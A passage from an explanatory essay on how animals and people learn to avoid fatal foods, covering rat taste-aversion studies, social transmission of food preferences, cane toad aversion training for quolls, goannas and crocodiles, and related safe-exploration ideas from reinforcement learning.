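# Learning safety without fatal trial and error through inherited cultural knowledge

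## Why ordinary trial and error fails when a mistake is fatal

People everywhere know that some of the plants, fish and fungi around them are poisonous, and some peoples live on poisonous roots that they make safe through long preparation. How people first learned that a plant kills is a puzzle, because someone who dies from eating an unknown plant learns nothing and can warn nobody, while someone who never eats it does not find out that it is poisonous. The wider problem is how to learn safety when a mistake may be an irreversible error, one that no later good action can make up for. Biologists and anthropologists have studied this problem in rats, infants, farmers and fishing communities, and computer scientists meet it in machines that learn by acting.

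Chinese tradition credits a single taster, Shen Nong, with finding out which plants and waters are dangerous. Known as the Divine Farmer, he is a half-mythical hero who is also said to have invented agriculture. In the *Huainanzi*, a text of the second century BCE, he tastes the hundred herbs and the water of the springs so that people will know what to avoid. He meets seventy poisons in one day, according to the translation by Wilms (2018) in the *Preface* to an English edition of the herbal that bears his name. An ordinary person would have died from the first deadly one. In the version told in the Public Domain Review's *The Legend of the Divine Farmer*, Shen Nong accidentally discovers tea, which turns out to be the antidote to almost seventy poisons.

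Even within the tradition, the knowledge did not all come from one man. Tao Hongjing, the scholar who compiled the herbal around 500, wrote that a long line of sages had enriched the Farmer's teachings. Wilms takes this as a sign that scholars of the time already saw the herbal as the product of thousands of years of oral transmission. That is much closer to the modern answer, which is that such knowledge takes many people because one learner can only do so much alone.

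### What a lone learner can find out

Ordinary trial and error works by correction. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated 100 foragers that chose again and again among ten options, which stand for foods or feeding places. Each option paid between 0 and 20 points. A forager began by expecting 10 points from everything, and after each choice it corrected its estimate by a simple rule:

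new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (reward − old estimate)

If a food yields 4 points, the forager's estimate falls from 10 to 8.2, then to 6.94, and keeps falling towards 4, so the forager picks that food less and less often. The estimate for a food that yields 18 points rises towards 18 in the same way. Psychologists use this rule to describe how people and animals learn from reward. Reinforcement learning uses similar rules to train an artificial agent by rewarding and penalising the results of its actions.

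The corrections help only if the forager does two things. First, it has to explore, which means trying options whose results it does not know. Otherwise it may keep eating an 11-point food without ever trying an 18-point food nearby. Second, it has to work out which earlier action caused a later good or bad result, which researchers call credit assignment. This is trivial in the simulation because every reward arrives immediately and comes from one option. It is much harder for someone who falls ill the morning after a meal of six dishes.

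The learner ends up with a policy, a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. "Eat what has done you no harm before, and try something new when you are hungry" is a policy. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a policy as a function from everything the agent has done and perceived so far to its next action. By that definition, a way of learning is itself a policy, and one can ask how well it does in different kinds of worlds.

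Trial and error does badly in worlds that contain fatal options. Lindström and colleagues made some of the ten options dangerous, so that a forager who chose one died half the time. The simulation removed the dead before the survivors updated their estimates, so a forager that died on its first try still expected 10 points from the option that killed it. The survivors were, if anything, worse informed, because they had collected a reward and might now value a deadly food highly. A forager that learned only from its own trials could not arrive at a suitably low estimate of a dangerous option, so only an inborn aversion could keep it away.

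Ordinary trial and error assumes that the learner survives each error and can do better later. Much of the mathematics of learning makes the same assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees of good performance essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) spells out the condition that makes this acceptable, called ergodicity, which means that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. Under that condition, it is sensible to explore by favouring whatever one has tried least. But most physical systems would break before they had explored very much, and death is the clearest example of a state with no way back. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically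 Optimal Agent* (2020) describes it as well known that learners designed for worlds without traps fall into traps when there are some. For example, a person who favours untried foods will be drawn to a plant that has killed everyone who ate it.

### Fifty foods, one of them fatal

Suppose a valley holds fifty kinds of food. A single meal of one kind kills within the hour, and the other forty-nine are harmless. Nothing in the fatal food's look, smell or taste shows that it is dangerous.

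If one of fifty foods is deadly, a loner who tries to test them all will die. In half of the possible orders, he dies within the first twenty-five. Stopping early lowers his risk only by leaving foods untested. If he plans to stop after ten, he has a one-in-five chance of dying, and if he survives, he knows only that one of the other forty is deadly. His next new food is also more dangerous than his first, with a one-in-forty chance of killing him instead of one in fifty.

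Suppose one of fifty foods is deadly, and fifty people each test a different one and share the results. Each person runs a one-in-fifty risk of dying. One dies, and the forty-nine survivors know which of the fifty foods are safe. Their children can learn this from them without anyone else dying. If the fifty people had kept their results to themselves, one would still have died, but each survivor would know only one safe food. If each had tested every food alone, all fifty people would have died.

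A loner can't learn from a fatal poisoning because there is no survivor who saw what happened. Adding one other person would be enough to solve this. One eats the foods in turn until something kills him, and the other watches. Again one person dies, and if the watcher knows that the valley has only one poison, he now knows which food it is and that the rest are safe. Spreading the tests over fifty people makes the risk fairer and the learning faster, but it isn't necessary for learning which food is poisonous.

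The arithmetic assumes favorable conditions, including that survivors can tell what caused a death. If the dead taster had eaten five untested foods that day, a cautious group would forbid all five and lose four good ones, while a careless group might blame the wrong food and keep eating the poison. If a fever happened to kill a second taster that week, the group would forbid a harmless food. It might never forbid a poison that acts only after months of daily meals.

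Someone also has to remember the death and pass it on, and the dead cannot. Some of the foragers of Lindström and colleagues inherited their parents' estimates but could not watch their neighbours. Their parents had, by necessity, not died of anything yet, so what they handed down covered the good options and left out the deadly ones. Foragers that could watch others as well did much better on this point. A watcher that saw another forager die entered the event as a reward of −1000, which takes an estimate of 10 down to −293 in one step, and its offspring then started life with the warning. (Watching and inheriting were free and error-free in the simulation, so this is a best case.)

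A group can learn from a fatal mistake only if some of its members survive it. If fifty people share one pot of a new stew, they have tested it only once, and it could kill them all. When Lindström and colleagues let the dangers shift over time, so that a safe option could become deadly, they had to limit dangerous options to one in ten because the population collapsed with more. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts poisonous foods among the hazards that shaped human attitudes to risk through trial and error. People could learn this way because each disaster left plenty of survivors, but a disaster that ended humankind would leave nobody to learn from it.

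### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Plaut and colleagues use a small example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, to show why even a clever learner cannot manage alone. The learner faces two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The learner cannot ignore an untried action that may lead to the high reward, but trying it risks getting the low reward forever.

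*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains an earlier, numerical version. The reward is 1 at every step in Heaven and 0 at every step in Hell, and the learner lives for 1,000 steps. In one possible world, A, the first action leads to Heaven, and in the other, B, the second does. A learner that takes the first action collects 1,000 in world A and 0 in world B, and taking the second action reverses these totals. Choosing by coin toss gives an average of 500 in each world. No policy can guarantee a higher average in both, because making one action more likely raises the average in one world and lowers it equally in the other. A learner that knew which world it was in would get 1,000 every time.

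Intelligence does not help, because the two worlds look exactly the same before the choice and the learner has nothing to reason from. It finds out which world it is in only after choosing, when it can no longer use the knowledge. A longer life makes the average loss larger, since with 10,000 steps the coin-tosser falls short by 5,000 on average instead of 500. So no learner without outside information can be guaranteed to do well.

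*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests counting an irreversible mistake as one wrong decision, rather than as the loss of all the reward that would have followed, because people shouldn't be blamed too much for choices made with too little information. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner trapped in Hell then counts as a success, since no action there is better than any other. The lenient count seems right for assigning blame, but it doesn't help a person decide whether to eat an unfamiliar plant, because someone who dies on the first bite has also made only one mistake.

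A real eater can also leave the plant alone. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies learners that may abstain when what they face looks unfamiliar. But someone who refuses every unknown food to avoid being poisoned may starve in a valley with forty-nine good things to eat.

### Where outside information can come from

Plaut and colleagues group theoretical approaches to the problem of fatal mistakes into three types: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the learner enough knowledge in advance, and letting it ask for help. Their own algorithms take the third approach by asking a mentor. Animals learning what to eat have a more varied mix of solutions.

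- Inborn caution can keep an animal away from a danger it has never met, because ancestors without the caution left fewer descendants.
- Survivable warnings, such as a bitter taste or a night of vomiting after a small bite, let a learner find out about a fatal dose from a dose that does not kill.
- Other people can show or say what is dangerous, and a witness can report a death that the victim cannot.
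- Inherited practice carries the results of old trials to people who may not know that the trials ever took place.
- Reasoning from similar cases lets someone who knows one deadly berry stay away from another that looks like it.

Social learning means learning from what others do, say or have survived, instead of from one's own trials. Over generations, a group's practices change as people copy some variants more than others. This process, called cultural evolution, can produce things that no participant designed. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich's account of it, with cassava, a root that releases cyanide, as the main example. Somebody stumbles on a step that seems to make the root less risky. Others copy it, someone later adds another step, and after enough generations the group has a long procedure that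 works. On this account, no single person solved the problem, so there is no need for a Divine Farmer. Copying can also preserve useless steps, since people who do not know why a procedure works cannot easily tell which parts they could drop.

These sources can also interfere with each other. When Lindström and colleagues let their foragers evolve inborn preferences, far fewer died from dangerous options, but the population gathered less food because foragers kept to a few options and missed better ones. When the dangers stayed the same across generations, inborn preferences could replace much of what foragers learned from their parents. When new dangers could appear, inborn preferences helped little, and foragers that both watched their neighbours and inherited their parents' estimates took over the population.

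## How rats and wild predators learn about poison

Norway rats eat almost anything, and the available food differs from one barn or sewer to the next, so an inborn list of poisons would be of little use to them. They have an inborn dislike of bitter tastes, but they also treat any new food as possibly dangerous, eat very little of it at first, and avoid the taste afterwards if they fall ill. People trying to poison rats did some of the earliest research on these habits.

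### Small first samples

A rat that finds an unfamiliar food leaves it alone at first, then nibbles at it, and eats more only if it feels no ill effects. Biologists call this wariness of new foods neophobia. *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet* (Modlinska and Pisula, 2020) describes rats as wary of new foods but eager to explore new surroundings.

Nibbling helps because the harm depends on the dose. Suppose ten grams of some food contain twice the lethal dose of a poison for a rat. A rat that eats all ten grams dies, but a rat that starts with one gram takes in only a fifth of a lethal dose. It may get sick, but it survives and can learn to avoid the food. A loner in the valley of fifty foods could not do this because any meal of the wrong food was fatal. Nibbling also fails if a tiny amount of the poison is lethal or if a small dose produces no symptoms.

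During the Second World War, Charles Elton and his colleagues at Britain's Bureau of Animal Population ran into this defence while looking for ways to kill rats and mice. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) recounts that the rodents often sampled the poisoned baits but ate too little to die. They became very ill, recovered, and then stopped eating the bait. Julian Rzóska, one of the investigators, surmised that the animals blamed the food the team had mixed with the poison. They could give up that food as long as they had other things to eat.

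Exterminators did better with anticoagulants, poisons from the 1940s that stop blood from clotting. The poisons act so slowly that a rat has eaten a lethal dose before it feels any symptoms, according to Modlinska and Pisula. A cautious rat that samples the bait notices nothing wrong and goes back for more.

### Blaming the taste

A small sample is useful only if the rat then works out which food made it ill. This credit assignment is hard because between the meal and the illness the rat has run about, heard noises and perhaps eaten something else. A rat would hardly ever identify a poison if it learned the way many psychologists of the 1950s believed animals did, able to link any kind of cue with any kind of consequence, but only when the two came within seconds of each other.

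John Garcia, who studied the effects of radiation on rats at a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco, noticed that after radiation sickness, rats stopped drinking from plastic bottles but still drank from glass ones. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste. When he gave rats water sweetened with saccharin during the radiation, they avoided saccharin for more than a month after a single experience. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion, a lasting avoidance of a taste that was followed by illness.

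Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, then tested whether rats connect illness with taste in particular. Groups of ten rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick also set off a flashing light and a clicking noise, so the rats met all three cues at once. Some groups then became ill from X-rays or a toxin, while others received electric shocks to the feet. After several rounds, the experimenters offered sweet water without the light and noise, and plain water with them. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but kept drinking the "bright-noisy water", while the shocked rats did the reverse.

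The reversal rules out two simpler explanations. If all the rats had avoided the sweet water, taste might just have been the most noticeable cue. If the ill rats had learned more about everything, illness might just have been the harsher punishment. Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that neither explanation predicts that the stronger cue will change with the punishment.

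Domjan also notes that the experiment had no control groups, which is a serious weakness. Illness alone makes rats warier of new flavours for a while, and a shock makes them warier of unfamiliar lights and sounds. So after several rounds, the rats might have avoided the sweet water without having connected it with their illness.

Domjan and a doctoral student, Van Miller, addressed the problem in 1981. They gave each rat one trial, in which licking produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. The rat then received a shock, an injection of lithium chloride (a salt that causes nausea), or a harmless injection. The next day, the rats that had been shocked received lithium and the rats that had received lithium were shocked, so each of these rats experienced both, but only one had followed the light or taste. Four days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if it had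 come before the shock and the taste if it had come before the illness. Rats that had received the light before the illness or the taste before the shock showed no sign of having learned the connection. General wariness cannot explain this difference, because all of these rats had been both shocked and made ill.

Rats can also learn a taste aversion when the illness comes long after the taste. Garcia, in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, reports that delays of up to 30 minutes between a sweet drink and a nauseating injection had little effect on the strength of the aversion. Domjan mentions learning over delays of four to six hours, which researchers have not found in any other kind of learning. The aversion was also just as strong in rats that Garcia's group first tested a month after the illness.

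The aversion weakens as the delay between drinking and poisoning grows. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned safety" as a mechanism in long-delay taste-aversion learning in rats*, argued that this happens because the rat comes to regard the taste as safe, not because it forgets what it drank. They first showed that rats remember harmless drinks well. Rats that had drunk a protein solution once, three weeks before it was paired with poison, formed a weaker aversion to it than rats for which it was new. If a drink still affects a rat after three weeks, the rat is unlikely to have forgotten it within six hours.

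Kalat and Rozin then compared rats that drank a new solution half an hour before being poisoned with rats that drank it both at that time and three and a half hours earlier. If forgetting were the problem, the second group should have learned at least as much as the first, because its latest taste was just as recent. It learned less, and the result held in four versions of the experiment with different solutions and delays. How much the rats learned depended on the time since they had first tasted the solution without falling ill.

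This way of learning suits the problem of poison. Poison usually enters an animal through its mouth, so taste is a better clue than sight or sound. Toxins take time to absorb, so an animal that considered only the last few seconds would miss the cause. An animal that needed ten poisonings to learn might die before it did. Rats are also more likely to associate illness with a new taste than a familiar one, even if they tasted the familiar one closer to when they became ill. This makes sense because they have already eaten the familiar food without harm.

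Rats inherit a tendency to suspect new tastes from the past few hours when they fall ill, and each rat learns from its own experience which particular food to avoid. This tendency works for any poison, old or new, that has a recognisable taste and makes the rat ill soon enough.

### Why a mistaken aversion lasts

An animal that learns from a single illness will sometimes blame the wrong food. Someone who tries a new dish and comes down with flu that night may never want the dish again. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream just before chemotherapy, which can cause severe nausea. American Scientist reports that these children later ate less of it than children who had received no chemotherapy or had received it without eating the ice cream first, even though the ice cream had done them no harm. Bernstein made use of this mistake by giving children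 a new food before treatment, so that they would turn against that food instead of their normal diet.

Such mistakes tend to last because the learner stops collecting evidence. Lindström's foragers followed a correction rule that changes an estimate only after the forager eats the food or sees what happens to another forager. Suppose a lone forager correctly expects 10 points from a food, but a passing fever makes one meal seem worth −50. Its estimate drops to −8. Two more ordinary meals would raise the estimate to −2.6 and then about 1.2, and further meals would bring it back towards 10. But a forager that has anything better to eat will avoid the food, so its estimate stays at −8 for life. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a forager that overrates a food keeps eating it and lowers its estimate.

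A rat with plenty of other food is better off erring on the side of avoidance. If it wrongly avoids one harmless food out of twenty, it loses a little variety, but returning to a poison may kill it. Avoidance becomes more harmful if the food is a staple, or if the rat wrongly rejects so many foods that it has little left to eat.

An aversion can also be partly justified but too broad. Rick Shine, a biologist who works on poisonous toads, said in Australian Geographic's *Taste training for northern quolls* that he drank too much Scotch at 18 and still had not touched it at 60. His illness was evidence against drinking a large amount of whisky, but he gave up small amounts too, so he had not tested in 42 years whether they would make him ill.

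### What rats learn from another rat's breath

An animal can learn from another animal about a food it no longer eats or has never tried. The psychologist Bennett Galef and his colleagues studied how rats do this. In the usual experiment, a "demonstrator" rat eats food with a new flavour, such as cinnamon or cocoa, then spends time with an "observer" rat. The observer later chooses between that flavour and another new one, and tends to prefer the one the demonstrator ate.

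The observer can pick up a food preference without watching the other rat eat. Agee and Monfils (2018), in *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration*, explain that the preference depends on smelling the food together with carbon disulphide, a substance in rats' breath. Earlier researchers found that an observer can pick up the preference even while anaesthetised. Contact time may matter, since observers in Agee and Monfils's experiment showed a clear preference after 30 minutes with a demonstrator but not after 15.

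Rats come to prefer a food they smell on another rat's breath, even when that rat is ill. In *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats*, Galef, Wigmore and Kennett (1983) let demonstrators eat a new food, made them sick with lithium chloride, and put them together with observers. The observers showed no aversion to the food. Agee and Monfils cite several studies in which ill demonstrators were just as effective as healthy ones at passing on a preference.

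The contact can even undo an aversion that a rat has learned for itself. Galef, McQuoid and Whiskin (1990), in *Further evidence that Norway rats do not socially transmit learned aversions*, first taught observers to avoid an unfamiliar food. The observers' aversion was much weaker after they met poisoned demonstrators that had eaten the food. This effect would help a rat whose aversion was mistaken, but it can also remove a correct one, because the observer responds to a smell and takes no account of the other rat's illness.

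Agee and Monfils tested whether rats learn to distrust a demonstrator whose food was followed by illness. Each of 24 observers met two demonstrators on different days and ate the food it had smelled on each one's breath. The researchers injected 18 of the observers with lithium chloride after one of these meals to make them ill. The observers later met both demonstrators at once, each with another new food on its breath, and did not favour the one whose earlier food had been harmless. The experiment gives no sign that rats keep track of which demonstrator's food preceded their illness, though with so few animals it could have missed a small effect.

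Rats can, however, tell that another rat is sick. In experiments on the "poisoned partner" effect, rats that drank a new liquid while sharing a cage with a poisoned rat later avoided the liquid. Their companion's illness affected them somewhat as their own would have. Unlike the rats in Galef's experiments, these rats had tasted the liquid themselves. Galef and colleagues also confirmed in 1983 that the smell of a food on another rat could become a warning if illness followed the smell. So rats have both abilities they would seem to need to learn from a poisoned demonstrator, but they did not combine them.

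Kuan and Colwill disputed the view that rats never learn aversions from each other, reporting in 1997 that they had demonstrated a socially transmitted aversion. Galef and Whiskin (2000), in *Demonstration of a socially transmitted flavor aversion in rats?*, then ran three experiments in which each observer rat met two demonstrators together. One had eaten cinnamon-flavoured food and the other cocoa-flavoured food, and one of the two was ill. Given 22 hours to choose between the flavours, the observers ate as much cinnamon food when the cinnamon eater had been ill as when it had been healthy. Galef and Whiskin concluded that the 1997 result may not be general, which leaves open the possibility that rats learn aversions from each other under some narrow conditions.

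### When it pays to notice a sick neighbour

It seems wasteful for a rat to ignore a poisoned neighbour, especially since other animals do not. A red-winged blackbird avoids an unpleasant food after seeing another bird react to it once, and day-old chicks have a similar ability. In *Explaining social learning of food preferences without aversions*, Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001) used a simulation to look for conditions in which evolution would produce the rats' behaviour.

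Up to 500 simulated rats lived in 25 nests and foraged at 50 sites. One food type in ten was toxic. A toxic meal killed a rat with a fixed probability, called the lethality level, and otherwise made it sick. A rat that got sick avoided that food afterwards. Only ten types of food were available at any time, and every 16 days a new type replaced an old one, so the rats kept meeting foods they did not know.

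Each rat inherited four genes:

- Gene E set the probability that it would eat a food it did not know.
- Gene S determined whether it smelled its nest-mates' breath.
- Gene P set the proportion of nest-mates that it smelled.
- Gene D determined whether it took account of their health. A rat with this gene learned to avoid a new food that it smelled on a sick nest-mate, while a rat without it came to prefer any new food that it smelled.

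Smelling and judging health each used some energy, and a rat with gene D confused sick and healthy nest-mates one time in twenty. Rats that ate well reproduced and passed on their genes with occasional mutations. Noble and colleagues tried 21 lethality levels from 0 to 1, with ten runs at each. Each run lasted 25,000 simulated days, or more than 80 generations.

At lethality below about 0.3, the rats ate almost every new food and ignored their nest-mates, since a mistake usually caused only brief sickness. As lethality rose, poisoning grew to about 80% of all deaths, and then the rats' behaviour changed abruptly. At around 0.4, they rarely tried new foods and smelled about eleven nest-mates a day, learning preferences from healthy ones and aversions from sick ones. Above about 0.55, they behaved as real Norway rats do. They hardly ever tried a new food and still smelled each other's breath,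 but they no longer took account of sickness.

Copying without checking can be good enough partly because rats that ate a deadly food are often not alive to be copied. Suppose a tenth of foods are toxic and kill 90% of the rats that eat them. A rat that tries an unknown food then has a 9% chance of dying. If it first smells the food on a living nest-mate that picked it at random, the chance that the food is toxic is only about 1.1%, and the chance that eating it will be fatal is about 1%. Copying helps less when poisons are less lethal, because more of the rats that ate them survive to be copied. If toxic foods kill 40% of the rats that eat them, copying cuts the risk of death from 4% to 2.5%.

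The other reason is that sick rats become rare. About 13 in every 1,000 rats came home sick when lethality was 0, and 3.3 in 1,000 when it was 0.4. At a lethality of 1 none did, because every poisoned rat died where it had eaten. When almost no nest-mates are sick, most of those a rat judges to be sick are healthy, and each such mistake loses it a useful food. Noble and colleagues tested this explanation by adding sick rats so that there were always at least 3.3 per 1,000. The rats then continued to distinguish between sick and healthy nest-mates at every higher lethality level. Preventing rats from wrongly rejecting good food had a similar but smaller effect.

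The result depends heavily on the assumption that fatal poisons kill at once. When the simulation let dying rats return to the nest and show their sickness, evolution favoured gene D even at high lethality. Nobody knew whether natural poisons usually kill wild rats before they get home. Noble and colleagues acknowledge that if they don't, the model can't explain why real rats ignore sickness. Slow rat poison does let a poisoned rat get home, where it can pass on a preference for the bait.

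The energy costs and error rates were also guesses. Setting any one of them to zero preserved the general pattern but changed the range of lethality in which rats paid attention to sickness. For example, at lethalities between 0.6 and 0.8, evolution worked against gene D only if all the costs and errors were present. The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.55 are therefore specific to this simulation and should not be expected in wild rats.

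Noble and colleagues also assumed that the simulated colonies began with cautious social learners, because in trial runs that started with random genes, the population often died out at high lethality. At the start, every rat smelled its nest-mates, ate an unknown food only one time in 200, and had accurate knowledge of the ten foods then available.

That knowledge was out of date within 160 days, when the last of the ten foods had disappeared, so it cannot explain how the colonies lasted for 25,000 days. The caution lasted, and enough rats still occasionally tasted unfamiliar foods to discover new ones. At low lethality the rats lost their caution too, so the starting conditions did not determine every outcome. But in the most dangerous worlds, the simulation shows only that a cautious colony can survive, not how a colony of reckless and ignorant rats could have become cautious before it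 died out.

Noble and colleagues predicted that animals such as blackbirds and chicks, which do learn aversions from others, face poisons that are less often fatal. When a bird survives a bad-tasting mouthful, others can see its reaction and learn from it. In *Social transmission of avoidance among predators facilitates the spread of novel prey*, Thorogood, Kokko and Mappes (2018) showed great tits a video of another great tit wiping its beak and shaking its head after tasting something bitter. When the watchers later searched an aviary for artificial prey, they ate fewer of the conspicuous, bitter ones than birds that had not seen this reaction.

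### Small toads before large ones

For wild predators in Australia, the first taste of cane toad poison is usually fatal. People released the toads in Queensland in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane, but the toads failed to control them and spread across the tropical north. Most Australian predators have no evolutionary history with this kind of poison and die within minutes of trying to eat an adult toad (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024, *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*). Populations of the yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard of the kind Australians call goannas, have fallen by more than 90% in many places.

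A young toad contains much less poison than an adult, and a goanna that eats one gets sick but usually survives. However, adult toads generally invade an area first and then breed there, so the young toads appear after many of the predators have died. Biologists therefore tried to give predators a first encounter with toads that they would survive.

O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, studied the northern quoll, a small marsupial carnivore. According to Live Science's *Deadly Cane Toad Is Marsupial's Last Supper*, the researchers gave some quolls a toad weighing less than two grams, too small to kill them, along with a chemical that made them feel sick. They then offered trained and untrained quolls a live toad in a plastic container and watched with a hidden camera. The trained quolls were less likely to attack.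 After release with radio collars, the 31 trained quolls survived up to five times longer than the others, according to Scientific American's *Don't eat that*. That figure is a maximum, so the typical benefit is unclear, and the researchers did not yet know how long the aversion would last.

*Ecological immunization* (Ward-Fear, 2016) gives clearer figures from a trial with goannas. Researchers trained free-ranging yellow-spotted monitors by offering them small live toads on a fishing pole, and followed trained and untrained lizards for 18 months. Only one of the 31 untrained lizards survived for more than 110 days, compared with nine of the 16 trained ones. The longest that a trained lizard was known to survive among toads was 482 days. One lesson was still far from complete protection, since almost half of the trained lizards did not reach 110 days.

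Another method taught lizards to refuse toads but did not help them survive in the wild. *Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards* describes trials in which recently captured goannas ate sausages of toad flesh laced with lithium chloride. They quickly learned to refuse live toads, as the lizards in the fishing-pole trial had done, but after release they survived no longer than untrained lizards. One possible reason is that a sausage is too unlike a live toad in the grass. The comparison with the fishing-pole trial is imperfect because the sausage-trained lizards had also been captured, while the others were trained where they lived. Still, the result shows that refusing a toad soon after training is weak evidence that an animal will refuse one months later.

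It also matters which cue a predator learns to avoid. A rat can nibble a suspicious food and stop, but a quoll that has to bite an adult toad to recognise the taste may already have taken too much poison. Managers would therefore like predators to recognise toads by sight or smell. Garcia describes an encouraging experiment in which hawks became ill after eating a black mouse. If the mouse had tasted normal, the hawks later refused both black and white mice. If it had also had a distinctive taste, they backed away from the next black mouse on sight but readily ate white ones. The taste had helped them learn what the dangerous mouse looked like. Combining cues seems to work less well in quolls. *Taste overshadows less salient cues to elicit food aversion in endangered marsupial* reports in its title that taste crowded out the less noticeable cues.

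The Kimberley in north-western Australia is too large and rugged to train goannas one at a time. For a study published in 2024, Georgia Ward-Fear, Rick Shine and their partners, including the Bunuba Rangers, released about 200,000 cane toad eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of seven sites just ahead of the invasion. The releases took place over two wet seasons, according to Scientific American's *Releasing Baby Cane Toads Teaches Predators to Avoid Toxic Adults*. The researchers explain in The Conversation's *We can't eradicate deadly cane toads* that the eggs came from wild females about to lay nearby, so they moved toads without adding any. They monitored the goannas with cameras beside punctured tins of sardines.

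At the four sites without releases, goanna populations fell by as much as 94%. At the three sites with releases, they ended the study at between 35% and 140% of their earlier levels (Molloy, 2024, *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads*). That is a large difference, even with only seven sites, but one population at a release site still lost about two-thirds of its goannas.

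The 2024 team baited freshwater crocodiles with dead adult toads. They removed the heads, organs and poison glands, and injected the hind legs with lithium chloride. Over the study they hung 2,395 baits just above the water in four gorge systems. Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night of a five-night trial and 51% on the last.

The researchers also hung up chicken necks on the first and last nights to check whether the crocodiles were simply full. At Scrooten, an isolated group of pools, crocodiles at first took 96% of the toads and 92% of the chicken. By the fifth night they took only 26% of the toads but still 76% of the chicken. Bait-taking fell more slowly where crocodiles could move in from other stretches of river, probably because the newcomers had not yet learned to avoid the toads.

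The best evidence on deaths comes from Danggu Geikie Gorge. Toads reached the gorge in 2019, and the team put out baits there in late 2021. Roundwater, a series of pools five kilometres downstream, had no baits. The table shows how many crocodiles Ward-Fear and colleagues reported dead, and what share of the local population they made up.

| Year | Danggu (baited in late 2021) | Roundwater (never baited) |
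|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 (0.5%) | no figure |
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | no figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, including 3 after baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report an immediate 95% fall in crocodile deaths at Danggu, but that figure compares all of 2020 with only the part of 2021 after the baiting. Nine of the twelve deaths in 2021 happened before the trials ended. There were 63 deaths in all of 2020, so deaths may already have been falling for some other reason. The first full year after the baiting, 2022, is a fairer test. That year, 11% of the Danggu crocodiles died, a little over a third of the 2020 rate, while Roundwater lost 36%. The baits probably saved many crocodiles, but Roundwater was the only unbaited site for comparison and had about 22 animals.

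At two other places, Scrooten and Windjana Gorge, the researchers recorded four crocodile deaths at each before or during the first baiting and none afterwards, through 2022. Toads had only just arrived there, and many more crocodiles should have died, based on what happened at other rivers. Neither place had an unbaited population nearby for comparison.

The researchers could not identify individual crocodiles on camera, so they could not check whether those that took a bait were the ones that survived. Lithium chloride is also salty, and the crocodiles might have learned to avoid salty baits without learning to avoid live toads. The team could have tested this with a toad bait without lithium, but did not include one. The low death rates suggest that the crocodiles did learn to avoid live toads.

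The effect of one round of baits did not always last. When the team returned to Windjana Gorge a year later, crocodiles again took many baits at first, then gave them up faster than before. Adults tend to stay in the same area, so some had probably lost their aversion and needed a reminder. A bait is a safer reminder than an adult toad, and the researchers recommend several years of baiting after toads arrive.

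Ward-Fear and Shine hope that goannas will need only a single release of young toads. Once the invading toads breed, their young should give each new generation of lizards a chance to learn to avoid toads and survive. However, *Choose your meals carefully* notes that yellow-spotted monitors remain rare in areas with established toads, even though those toads also produce young. Perhaps too few lizards survived the first wave of toads to rebuild the population. If so, saving more of them at the start could allow it to recover.

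*Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodile populations living alongside toads came to avoid toad baits in less than eight years. Some of those crocodiles may have learned from eating a small toad. But a population can also become more careful without any learning, because the animals most willing to eat toads have died.

Conservationists have continued to train quolls. *Dambimangari rangers recognised for Indigenous-led science teaching quolls to avoid cane toads* (Clark, December 2025) describes a project on the Kimberley coast that uses baits that look and smell like a toad and contain a chemical that causes nausea. The rangers said that the main difficulty was now scale, in a place where tides, weather and helicopter access limit where they can put baits. The plans for quolls, crocodiles and goannas all depend on each animal getting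 sick from a bait or a small toad, and none relies on parents to warn their young.

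## What infants and Fijian women learn from elders about dangerous food

Children eat what older people give them for years before they find their own food, so few ever have to test an unknown plant as a rat does. But a crawling baby can grab a leaf while nobody is looking, and a plant's shape and colour don't reliably show that it is toxic. Psychologists have therefore looked for signs that babies are careful around plants and learn from adults which ones are safe. Adults also learn from their elders. On one Fijian island, pregnant women give up several prized sea foods, mostly because their mothers and other older women taught them to. Two researchers have tried to measure how much poisoning this prevents.

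### Babies hesitate before touching plants

Wertz and Wynn (2014), in *Thyme to touch*, tested 47 infants aged 8 to 18 months at Yale University. Each infant sat on a parent's lap while an experimenter set out six objects, one at a time. Two were real plants (potted basil and parsley), two were realistic artificial plants, and two were man-made objects that the infants had never seen but that shared some features with the plants. One of these had a fringe of the same fabric leaves, dyed black, and the other had green beaded stalks that moved like a plant's. Parents kept their eyes closed and the experimenter looked down with a neutral face, so the infants got no hints. Each trial ended when the infant touched the leaves, or the matching part of a man-made object, or after 30 seconds.

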